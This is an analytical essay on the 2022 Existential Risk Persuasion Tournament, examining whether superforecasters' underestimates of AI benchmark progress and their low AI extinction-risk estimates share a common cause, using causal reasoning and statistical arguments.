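# Do low forecasts of AI progress and low estimates of AI extinction risk share a cause?

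## The two sets of forecasts and the question of a shared cause

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts and how they could make better ones, ran a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers would kill much or all of humanity by 2100. They also forecast dozens of nearer events, including how well AI systems would do on several standard tests. About half of the participants were experts on these dangers. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts.

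By mid-2025, AI had progressed more on the tests than either group had expected, and the superforecasters had expected the least progress. They had also put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about an eighth of the experts' figure. These two low judgments may share a cause. If they do, the superforecasters' errors on the tests are also evidence about the accuracy of their extinction estimate, and much stronger evidence than if they reached the two judgments separately.

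### Who took part

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger describes how the tournament began. He runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Many people were citing a table of personal risk estimates that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had published in his book *The Precipice*. Karger and Tetlock could not find a systematic survey to compare it with, so they recruited two groups of forecasters.

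Superforecasters earned that label by giving very accurate forecasts over a year or two in Tetlock's earlier tournaments, where volunteers answered questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts their share at about 1.5% of 14,300 participants. Their records mostly cover questions that resolve within two years, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and nobody has a track record on questions that take 78 years to resolve.

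"Domain expert" is a looser label. The organizers wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks, asked their contacts to pass the invitation on, and got about 500 applications. Two analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger called the group a convenience sample, made up of people willing to spend four months on the project. In the AI results, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists in this group.

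The institute's posts give different head counts. One written with Rose Hadshar lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a later one written with Bridget Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The later version is probably right, since Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he remembered about 100 superforecasters and between 80 and 100 experts. The published medians are the same either way.

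The groups differed in more than their forecasting records. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. According to an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, met nobody in the discussions with substantial expertise in machine learning, though McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants. Because of these differences, the gap between the two medians does not isolate the effect of forecasting skill on views about AI.

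### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Participants first gave forecasts and written reasons without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise again. Clancy (2023), an outside user of the data, estimates in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that people typically put in dozens of hours. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts, despite prizes for persuasive arguments.

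Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also got 45 randomly selected shorter-run questions and could choose to answer more.

For the short-run questions the organizers set money aside to pay for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula that makes honesty the best policy. The textbook example charges a forecaster the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who really believes the probability is *q* then expects to lose

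*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is zero only when *p* = *q*, so reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe can only lose them money.

This does not work for 2100. Few people will change an answer today for ten dollars in 78 years, and nobody could be paid after an extinction. The rule would also barely separate the two camps. If humanity survives, the squared penalty is 0.0009 for a forecast of 3% and 0.00001 for a forecast of 0.38%. Three months before the tournament opened, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) named slow feedback on accuracy as a main obstacle to useful forecasts of this kind.

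Their workaround was reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other people will say. On the long-run risk questions, each participant gave a personal estimate and then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers. Only the predictions of others' answers could earn a reward. Karger and coauthors had tested the method on three groups of 500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers became known. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people paid for neither. No one knows whether this result carries over to questions about 2100.

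The widely cited extinction figures are the personal estimates, which carried no financial incentive, whereas the short-run AI forecasts were rewarded for accuracy. The two judgments therefore differ in incentives as well as in subject and time span, and a forecaster could easily have taken more care over one than the other.

### The risk estimates

The organizers asked about catastrophe and extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

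The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* puts the superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI at 2.13%. The experts' median was 12%. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and between five and six times for catastrophe.

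The second ratio shows that most of the disagreement between the groups is already present at the 10% threshold for a catastrophe. Killing every last group of people on remote islands would be extremely hard, even for a hostile and capable machine. That is a natural explanation for very low extinction estimates, but it doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because a catastrophe doesn't require killing everyone.

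None of these small numbers should be treated as precise. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems a plausible reason to trust the comparison between the groups, but a weaker reason to trust the absolute level of either group's estimates.

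### The AI questions that have resolved

The forecasters finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten noted a leaked estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train. This was an early sign that the forecasters had been too cautious, because the superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later gave fuller results, covering 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of them concern what AI systems can do. The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to the result that AI systems later achieved.

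| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long | 20.1% | 43.5% |
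| International Mathematical Olympiad, gold-medal level | Six hard problems, set for the world's best school-age mathematicians, that call for full written proofs | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad was the largest surprise. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this result in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

Unlikely things do happen, so giving a low probability to something that then happens is not by itself a mistake. Four such surprises in the same direction look more like a mistake, but these four are not independent. They all depended on how fast language models would improve, and anyone who misjudged that would have missed on every line of the table.

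The experts also underestimated AI progress. They gave less than even odds to all four results, and they predicted the Olympiad result five years too late, compared with ten years for the superforecasters. The remaining questions are why the superforecasters underestimated progress more, and whether the same cause lowered their extinction estimates.

The organizers initially reported an even smaller difference. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprinted in 2023, they said the two groups' forecasts of 2030 performance on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY differed little or not at all. Both groups also expected advanced AI within the century, the superforecasters around 2060 and the experts around 2046. This could be consistent with the table because the groups may have had fairly similar middle estimates while the experts gave more probability to surprisingly fast progress. The superforecasters' error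 would then be partly overconfidence, and not only an expectation of slow progress.

Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found the superforecasters about as accurate as the other group, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

AI has since gone well past these tests. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's Olympiad, AFP reported in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest". In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder's "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning".

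### Three possible answers

The superforecasters' low forecasts of AI progress and low estimates of extinction risk could have come from the same disposition. Someone who assumes that the world changes slowly, and that people who predict dramatic change are usually wrong, will give lower odds to both rapid AI progress and human extinction, even if neither judgment leads to the other.

Alternatively, the superforecasters may have thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone by 2100 because they expected it to stay fairly weak for a long time. McCluskey's impression partly supports this. The discussions ended in large disagreements about whether AI would have a big impact this century, and McCluskey guessed that roughly half of that came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become. The superforecasters also raised their extinction estimates when the organizers asked them to assume that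 human-level AI arrives by 2070, though the estimates remained low.

The two judgments may have had little to do with each other. A superforecaster could have underestimated AI progress on the tests because they didn't follow machine learning closely, and given a low extinction estimate for other reasons, such as confidence that governments would step in or that people would keep dangerous systems away from anything vital. In that case, better information about AI in 2022 would have corrected the first forecast without much changing the second.

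## Shared cause, step in the reasoning, or separate judgments: what each predicts

The superforecasters gave low estimates of both AI progress and extinction risk, but this alone doesn't show that the two judgments are connected, because groups that differ in many ways will disagree about many unrelated things. Better evidence would come from checking whether the individuals with the lowest AI progress forecasts also gave the lowest extinction estimates. Even if they did, several different causal relationships could explain the pattern.

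### Ways to connect two judgments

Suppose two events, A and B, occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). The common cause principle, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out in *The Direction of Time* (1956), holds that A causes B, B causes A, or something earlier causes both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes Reichenbach's example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad on one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise. So each actor is ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on only 2.9% of nights.

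Both actors fall ill on 64% of the nights with bad food, which is 80% of 80%. So once you know the food was bad, learning that the leading man is ill doesn't change the chance that the leading lady is ill too. The same is true of the nights with good food. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" its effects from each other.

A disposition, such as an assumption that the world changes slowly, could lead a forecaster to give both a low forecast of AI progress and a low estimate of extinction risk. If nothing else connects the two, then among people who have this disposition to the same degree, those who expect less from AI should give extinction estimates no lower than anyone else's.

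Under mediation, a forecaster concludes that AI is unlikely to kill everyone because they doubt it will get very far. Two people with the same general outlook but different forecasts of AI progress should then also disagree about extinction risk. Among people who make the same progress forecast, general outlook should no longer be linked to extinction estimates.

People's views on extinction risk could also influence their forecasts of AI progress. Someone who finds talk of human extinction absurd may discount the other beliefs of people who take it seriously, including their forecasts of rapid progress. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied a two-month debate in 2023 between skeptics and people worried about AI. Their report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, mentions motivated reasoning as one possible source of the disagreement. It could affect the worried side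 as well, since a person who already fears extinction may believe reports of fast progress too readily. If influence in this direction were the main link, showing skeptics that AI had progressed faster than they expected would barely change their extinction estimates, because those estimates were never based on their progress forecasts.

If forecasters reached the two judgments separately, knowing one person's progress forecast would not help you guess that person's extinction estimate.

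### Why a correlation does not settle the matter

Suppose researchers measured every forecaster's outlook and found that, among forecasters with the same outlook, the two judgments were no longer correlated. This would fit a common cause, but it would also fit a chain in which the capability forecast shapes the outlook and the outlook shapes the extinction estimate. For example, a person might watch AI disappoint for thirty years, conclude from this that dramatic predictions generally fail, and then dismiss extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a common cause and a chain in either direction imply the same pattern of correlations.

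If outlook, capability forecast and extinction estimate all affect one another directly, the data rule out even less. Cintron and Thoemmes (2026), in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, give an example with three variables whose correlations are 0.10, 0.47 and 0.74. The indirect effect is 0.04 in the model that generated the data, but 0.65 in a model that reverses one arrow and fits the data exactly as well. When they allow for unmeasured causes, they count 109 causal diagrams consistent with the same three correlations.

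Forecasters also talk to each other, so members of one tournament team are not independent samples. If one teammate persuaded ten people to lower their estimates of both AI progress and extinction risk, the data would contain ten matching pairs of low estimates that all came from one person's influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem with sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries without a common cause. The usual answer is that successive years are not independent samples, because each year's sea level is close to the previous year's.

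Low progress forecasts and low risk estimates may also have several common causes. Holding only one fixed would then leave some correlation from the others, which a reader could mistake for mediation.

Researchers therefore need more than correlations to choose between the accounts. They can ask people to assume that advanced AI arrives and see whether their extinction estimates rise. They can also wait until capability forecasts prove wrong and see whether the people who made them revise their extinction estimates.

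### A model with one trait

A small model gives an idea of how strong a correlation to expect from a common cause. Let *T* be the strength of the trait, *C* a person's capability forecast and *R* the same person's extinction estimate in log-odds. Put all three on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that

*C* = *aT* + *u*

*R* = *bT* + *v*

where *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects each judgment. They have nothing to do with *T* or with each other. Because the scales are standardized, the correlation between *C* and *R* is the average of their product. Multiplying out gives *ab* times the average of *T*², which is 1, plus terms that average to zero. So the correlation is *ab*.

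Log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), suit extinction estimates because the estimates differ by factors of ten. In plain percentages, an estimate of 0.38% would look almost identical to one of 0.001%. In log-odds, the experts' median of 3% becomes −3.5 and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes −5.6.

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, the trait moderately influences both judgments, but the correlation between them is only 0.2, so each judgment would account for 4% of the variation in the other. If the true correlation is 0.2, a random sample of 80 people could easily show anything from about 0 to 0.4, and noisy measurement would shrink the observed correlation further. A correlation near zero in the tournament would therefore be only weak evidence against a common cause of this strength.

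The same trait could still produce visible differences between groups. If superforecasters averaged one standard deviation less of *T* than experts, their forecasts would average 0.5 standard deviations lower on AI progress and 0.4 lower on extinction risk. If superforecasters also had similar levels of *T*, their forecasts of progress and extinction risk would be almost uncorrelated within the group, even though *T* explained why the group's forecasts were low.

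Mediation adds a direct path of strength *d* from *C* to *R*, so the correlation becomes *ab* + *d*. With *d* = 0.3 in the example above, the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But a direct path of 0.5 with no shared trait would produce the same correlation. Separating the two contributions would require measuring *T*, the outlook on the world, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### How a capability forecast enters an extinction estimate

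Mediation has a more exact form than "AI will be weak, so it will be safe". Let AGI, or artificial general intelligence, mean AI that can fully substitute for human labor or is comparably transformative, as in the tournament's closing survey. The chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 is then

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction | no AGI)

where the upright bar means "given". The last product covers extinction caused by weaker systems, for example one that helps somebody build a biological weapon.

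One hypothetical forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and puts the chance of extinction at 3% if it arrives and 0.1% if it does not. The total extinction risk is then 2.42%. A second forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance but agrees about everything else, which makes the total 1.26%. This is pure mediation, because the whole difference between the totals comes from P(AGI). If both forecasters were asked to assume that AGI arrives, they would give the same extinction risk, 3%.

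A third forecaster generally distrusts dramatic predictions. This person also puts the chance of AGI at 40%, but thinks AGI would have only a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, for a total extinction risk of 0.26%. Even assuming AGI, the third forecaster's estimate is far below those of the other two. A common cause can lower every term in the formula, whereas mediation lowers only P(AGI).

The formula also limits how much mediation could explain. If we ignore the small no-AGI term and assume that the two groups agreed about the danger of AGI itself, the eightfold gap would have to come from P(AGI) alone. Even if the experts were certain of AGI by 2100, the superforecasters would have had to give it only about a 13% chance. But the median superforecaster expected advanced AI around 2060, so the typical one thought it more likely than not by 2100. If both groups' probabilities were between 50%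 and 100%, differences in P(AGI) could account for at most a factor of two.

That limit applies only to whether AGI arrives. When it arrives also matters, because an AI that appears in 2090 has less time to do harm before 2100 than one that appears in 2040. More importantly, a forecaster may expect AI to match people and still doubt that it will ever far surpass them. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the tournament had no question about superintelligence, and guessed that the forecasters might split about evenly on whether it would follow AGI. That doubt is about capabilities, but in the formula it lowers P(extinction | AGI). If the formula used "AI that is able to kill everyone" instead of "AGI", more of the disagreement would count as mediation.

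### Five candidate roots

The accounts so far describe how a cause might work, but not what it might be. Participants, organizers and outside researchers have suggested several causes, which would not all work in the same way.

Scaling skepticism is doubt that more computing power, data and spending will keep producing more capable AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, whose account Astral Codex Ten quoted, said many colleagues suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. One thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the colleague came to think the problem might be solvable. In a passage reprinted in the same post, however, the organizers wrote that the superforecasters'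 relative lack of worry did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter", a period when technical progress slows.

Some evidence on scaling skepticism comes from outside the tournament. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with that statement was 3.57 among AI safety researchers, 2.40 among academics and 2.29 among people in industry. The order was reversed for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, where safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. So the groups that were more doubtful of current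 methods were also less worried about catastrophic risks. However, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

The most strongly correlated beliefs in Field's data were about how AI would behave. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks. A person could hold these beliefs while expecting very rapid progress. Field also found that agreement with "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" correlated highly with other beliefs. That statement combines a forecast with a judgment about whether to worry, so some correlation with other measures of worry is built in, and that part isn't evidence of mediation.

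A normalcy prior is a starting assumption that the world changes slowly and that dramatic events are rare. Karger has proposed something close to it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from a careers-advice organization, his research found that skeptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while worried experts expect more abrupt shifts. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed the assumption of slow change among their skeptics. Believing that change is gradual would lower a forecaster's estimates of both AI progress and extinction risk, but believing that the world is resilient would lower only the extinction estimate, since a society's resilience doesn't affect whether a computer can pass a mathematics test.

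Another candidate is distrust of inside-view arguments with many steps. An inside view is a forecast based on the workings of the particular case, such as how a machine might acquire a dangerous goal and then act on it. In the debate that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments of this kind, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use in forecasting. If extinction requires five events in turn and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of extinction is 3.1%. At 33% for each, it is 0.4%. Those results are close to the medians of the two groups, so a moderate difference at every step could create the whole gap. The worried side would object that this calculation counts only one route to disaster, and any other route would add to the total.

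People may also pick up both judgments from their social circle. McCluskey could easily imagine someone who followed AI through headlines and academic reports for lay readers seeing 75 years of exaggeration, with success always about 30 years away. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both sides in their debate would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. They thought this probably reflected trust in what peers know more than a wish to conform. In Field's survey, the least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the safety literature. About 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. It isn't clear which way the influence runs, because worry is also a reason to read about safety. A social circle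 also doesn't have to encourage low estimates of both progress and risk. Technology enthusiasts, for example, might teach each other to expect rapid progress and dismiss the risk of extinction.

Finally, some forecasters may have a habit of giving a small number whenever a question describes something spectacular. Karger's admission to Rodriguez and Harris about very low probabilities is consistent with this. So is the public's sensitivity to being asked for odds, but that shows only that the form of an answer can matter a great deal, not that superforecasters have the habit. Forecasting tournaments could reward the habit on short-term questions, because most spectacular things do not happen within two years.

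### What each root predicts

The table lists what to expect from a person in whom one root is strong, compared with an otherwise similar person in whom it is weak. The entries follow from the definitions, not from data.

| Root | AI benchmarks | Other technologies | Nuclear and biological risk | AI extinction risk once AGI is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling skepticism | Low | No difference | No difference | Rises until most of the difference is gone |
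| Normalcy prior | Low | Low wherever fast change is possible | Low | Rises somewhat, stays low |
| Distrust of multi-step inside-view arguments | Little difference if a trend is available, low if rapid progress seems to rest on theory | Little difference if a trend is available | Low for unprecedented events, little difference for risks with a long record | Rises a little, since the assumption grants one step |
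| Shared peers and reading | Whatever the circle believes, low for circles that see AI as hype | No general pattern | No general pattern | Stays near the circle's usual view |
| Small numbers for dramatic events | Low probabilities for striking results, ordinary middle estimates | Low probabilities for breakthroughs, ordinary middle estimates | Low | Stays low |

Scaling skepticism is the only cause in the table that lowers estimates of extinction risk mainly by lowering forecasts of AI progress. It is also the easiest to test because it is a belief about AI and should not affect forecasts about fusion power, pandemics or nuclear war. If the superforecasters also gave lower forecasts than the experts on those subjects, scaling skepticism could be at most part of the explanation.

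A normalcy prior and a habit of giving small numbers would produce similar forecasts on questions about disasters, but questions that ask for a date or a quantity can separate them. Someone who expects slow change has reason to give a late median date, while someone who only gives low probabilities to striking events does not. The superforecasters' median date for gold at the Mathematical Olympiad was five years later than the experts', which favors the normalcy prior, or scaling skepticism, over small numbers alone. The organizers' early finding that the groups barely differed on three AI tests for 2030 supports the opposite conclusion.

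Distrust of long arguments explains a low extinction estimate very well, but it does not fit well as a common cause, because predicting next year's score on a test requires no long argument. It would lower benchmark forecasts only among people who thought of continued progress as a theory put forward by AI researchers rather than as a trend in the data. For everyone else, it would lower the extinction estimate while other influences determined the progress forecast, so the two would be separate judgments.

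The last column also needs some caution. Assuming AGI means accepting one dramatic change, which might make a person with a normalcy prior more open to the next one. A partial rise in risk estimates would therefore fit several rows. Only an extreme result, where estimates either rise to the experts' level or don't move at all, would rule out much.

### Does outside-view thinking explain both errors?

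An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Superforecasters are known for using it, which might explain both of their low judgments. They may have expected modest AI progress because AI had often disappointed, and continued survival because humanity had never gone extinct.

The extinction half of the argument appears in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, which notes that critics of long-range worries put the base rate of human extinction at zero. It also acknowledges that the past is of limited help here. Any species that looks back at its history will find that it has survived so far. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an unprecedented event, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* periods in which the event did not happen. Humans have existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the rule gives roughly 0.03% per century for extinction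 from any cause. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for AI alone is more than ten times as high.

On natural pandemics, superforecasters departed from the historical record in the opposite direction. Astral Codex Ten used the history of plagues to estimate about a 20% chance that a pandemic nobody engineered would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, which the post considered reasonable because medicine has improved. Strictly following the historical record would have produced a higher forecast than either group's, so outside views do not always produce low numbers, and superforecasters do not always stay close to them.

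An outside view of AI progress depends on which past cases count as similar. The skeptics McCluskey met thought of the internet and other technologies that had affected economic growth less than people predicted, and of AI's own history of broken promises. Someone else could have plotted the recent scores on MATH or MMLU and continued the line. That is also an outside view, because it uses past results and no theory of how language models work, and it gives a much higher forecast. Forecasts of AI test scores are not always too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that a later group's median predictions for 2025 were mostly close to the results, though one was 20 percentage points too low.

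Extinction forecasts also have competing comparison classes. The worried participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived among less intelligent ones. After humans reached most continents, many of the large mammals there died out. Like the 3,000 centuries of human survival, this is a comparison with past cases, but it leads to a grim forecast.

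So the outside view is too flexible to be the shared cause. People who use it get low estimates if they compare AI with the internet and the coming century with earlier ones, and high estimates if they compare AI with its own recent test scores and humanity with extinct species such as the mammoth. A shared cause would have to explain why a forecaster found the calmer comparison natural in both cases. A normalcy prior could explain that, and so could having colleagues who always use the same examples. But a forecaster could also choose the calmer comparison in only one case. In 2022, a forecaster could have extrapolated the trend in test scores and got the AI questions right, yet still have started from the long record of human survival and put the risk of extinction at 0.38%.

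## Patterns across forecasters and subjects in the 2022 tournament

If a single disposition lowered both judgments, the participants who expected the least AI progress should also have given the lowest odds of extinction. The organizers have the data to check this, because every participant estimated the extinction risk and many also forecast AI test scores. Their published results come close to this check but do not include it.

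### Accuracy and views on risk

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of each long-run risk was close to zero and not statistically significant.

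The sample contained few very poor forecasters, which may have made a link harder to detect. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The most and least accurate groups within the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

The better forecasters gave neither higher nor lower estimates of extinction risk than the rest. This doesn't count against a shared cause. If there were one, we would expect people whose AI forecasts were too low to have also given low extinction estimates, and an overall accuracy score is a poor way to test for that.

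### What an overall score can hide

The relevant measure is signed AI error, which is how far a person's AI forecasts missed and in which direction. An accuracy score ignores direction, so someone who forecast an AI system's score 20 points too low gets the same penalty as someone who forecast it 20 points too high.

On the AI questions, both groups underestimated progress, so the people with the highest forecasts were usually also the most accurate. But participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so a person who assumed slow change everywhere would have lost points on AI and gained them on climate. That person would also have done well on the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A general expectation that things will stay normal could therefore have lowered both AI forecasts and extinction estimates without showing up in the overall score.

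The 38 questions favored forecasters who expected either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple formulas that made those predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute says this is partly because the questions covered unlikely events and slow-moving quantities.

Even if the other subjects had been neutral, they would have diluted any link. Only four of the 38 questions concern what AI systems can do. Suppose that scores on all the questions vary equally and independently, and that only the AI scores are related to extinction estimates. A correlation of *r* between the AI score and the extinction estimate then becomes

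*r* × √(4/38) ≈ 0.32*r*

in the overall score, so a correlation of 0.20 shrinks to about 0.06. People who did badly on one AI question probably did badly on the others, which gives those questions more weight. But even if the four AI scores moved in perfect step, the figure would rise only to 0.11.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary and the short notice that introduced its full study, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, contain no correlation for the AI questions alone and none that uses signed errors.

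### Comparing the most and least worried

In 2024, before the organizers had scored the forecasts, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a more direct comparison. The researchers took the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried, looked for short-run questions on which the two groups' median forecasts were far apart, and found very few. Karger also thought that experts who disagreed about the cost of the largest AI training run did not disagree much about risk. The tournament report, as quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators.

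This comparison is better evidence than the accuracy correlations because it uses the forecasts themselves and so shows which group expected more progress. It counts against a strong common cause, and also against the idea that low forecasts of near-term progress largely explain low estimates of extinction risk. If people were unconcerned about extinction because they expected AI to stall, the least concerned third should have forecast noticeably less progress.

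Comparing medians can miss differences in uncertainty, though. The most worried third may have given typical median forecasts but thought a surprise more likely, as the experts seem to have done on three of the AI tests.

### How much a noisy measurement could miss

Any link between the two judgments would look weaker in the data than it really is. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences and not noise. If signed AI error has a reliability of 0.5 and extinction estimates have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.20 appears as

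0.20 × √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.13.

Both reliabilities are assumptions, but a low reliability for AI error is reasonable. The organizers asked each participant to answer only a random subset of the short-run questions, so a person's AI error might rest on two or three answers. Individual forecasts were also noisy. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, and pooling mainly removes errors that differ from person to person. It cannot remove an error that nearly everyone makes, such as expecting too little from AI.

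To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(0.1265))² + 3 ≈ 490 people.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The artanh function rescales correlations so that their sampling error is about the same whatever their size. Even if the link existed, the tournament's organizers would probably not have detected it. Their chance of doing so would be about 37% with all 169 participants and about 20% with only the superforecasters.

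Under the same assumptions, a true correlation of 0.20 would put the most and least worried thirds about 0.28 standard deviations apart on AI progress. With 56 people in each group, the sampling error of the difference between their medians is about 0.24 standard deviations, which could easily hide a gap that small. A true correlation of 0.50 would put the thirds about 0.7 standard deviations apart, which would be hard to miss. Karger's result is therefore fairly good evidence against a strong link, but almost no evidence against a weak one.

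### Two groups are one comparison

The gap between superforecasters and experts is one comparison between two groups, not a correlation across 169 people.

Two groups can have clearly different median forecasts of both AI progress and extinction risk even when the two forecasts are almost uncorrelated across individuals. For example, if the groups are equal in size, the superforecasters are 0.5 standard deviations lower on AI progress and 0.4 lower on extinction risk, and the two judgments are unrelated within each group, the correlation across everyone is only about 0.05.

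A correlation within each group between forecasts of AI progress and estimates of extinction risk would not prove that the same cause explains the difference between the groups. For example, general optimism might explain why some superforecasters gave lower extinction estimates than others, while the gap between superforecasters and experts might come mostly from how the organizers recruited the experts.

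### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

The clearest test of whether the superforecasters' caution was specific to AI comes from forecasts about two climate technologies: green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

| Question, for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
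| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide removed by direct air capture, tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on both questions, as they did with AI. This time they were more accurate than the experts, although still far off. Their forecast for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

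A normalcy prior can explain this, since it would make a forecaster expect less from any new technology, which was a mistake with AI and an advantage with carbon capture. Scaling skepticism cannot explain it, because doubts about computing power and data are irrelevant to the price of hydrogen. If the normalcy prior is the explanation, the superforecasters' low AI forecasts came from a rule of thumb that usually works.

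The climate results also suggest that the superforecasters did not have a strong prior that little would change, since they expected direct air capture to grow to 320,000 tonnes a year. They were cautious compared with the specialists, but they still expected much more change than occurred.

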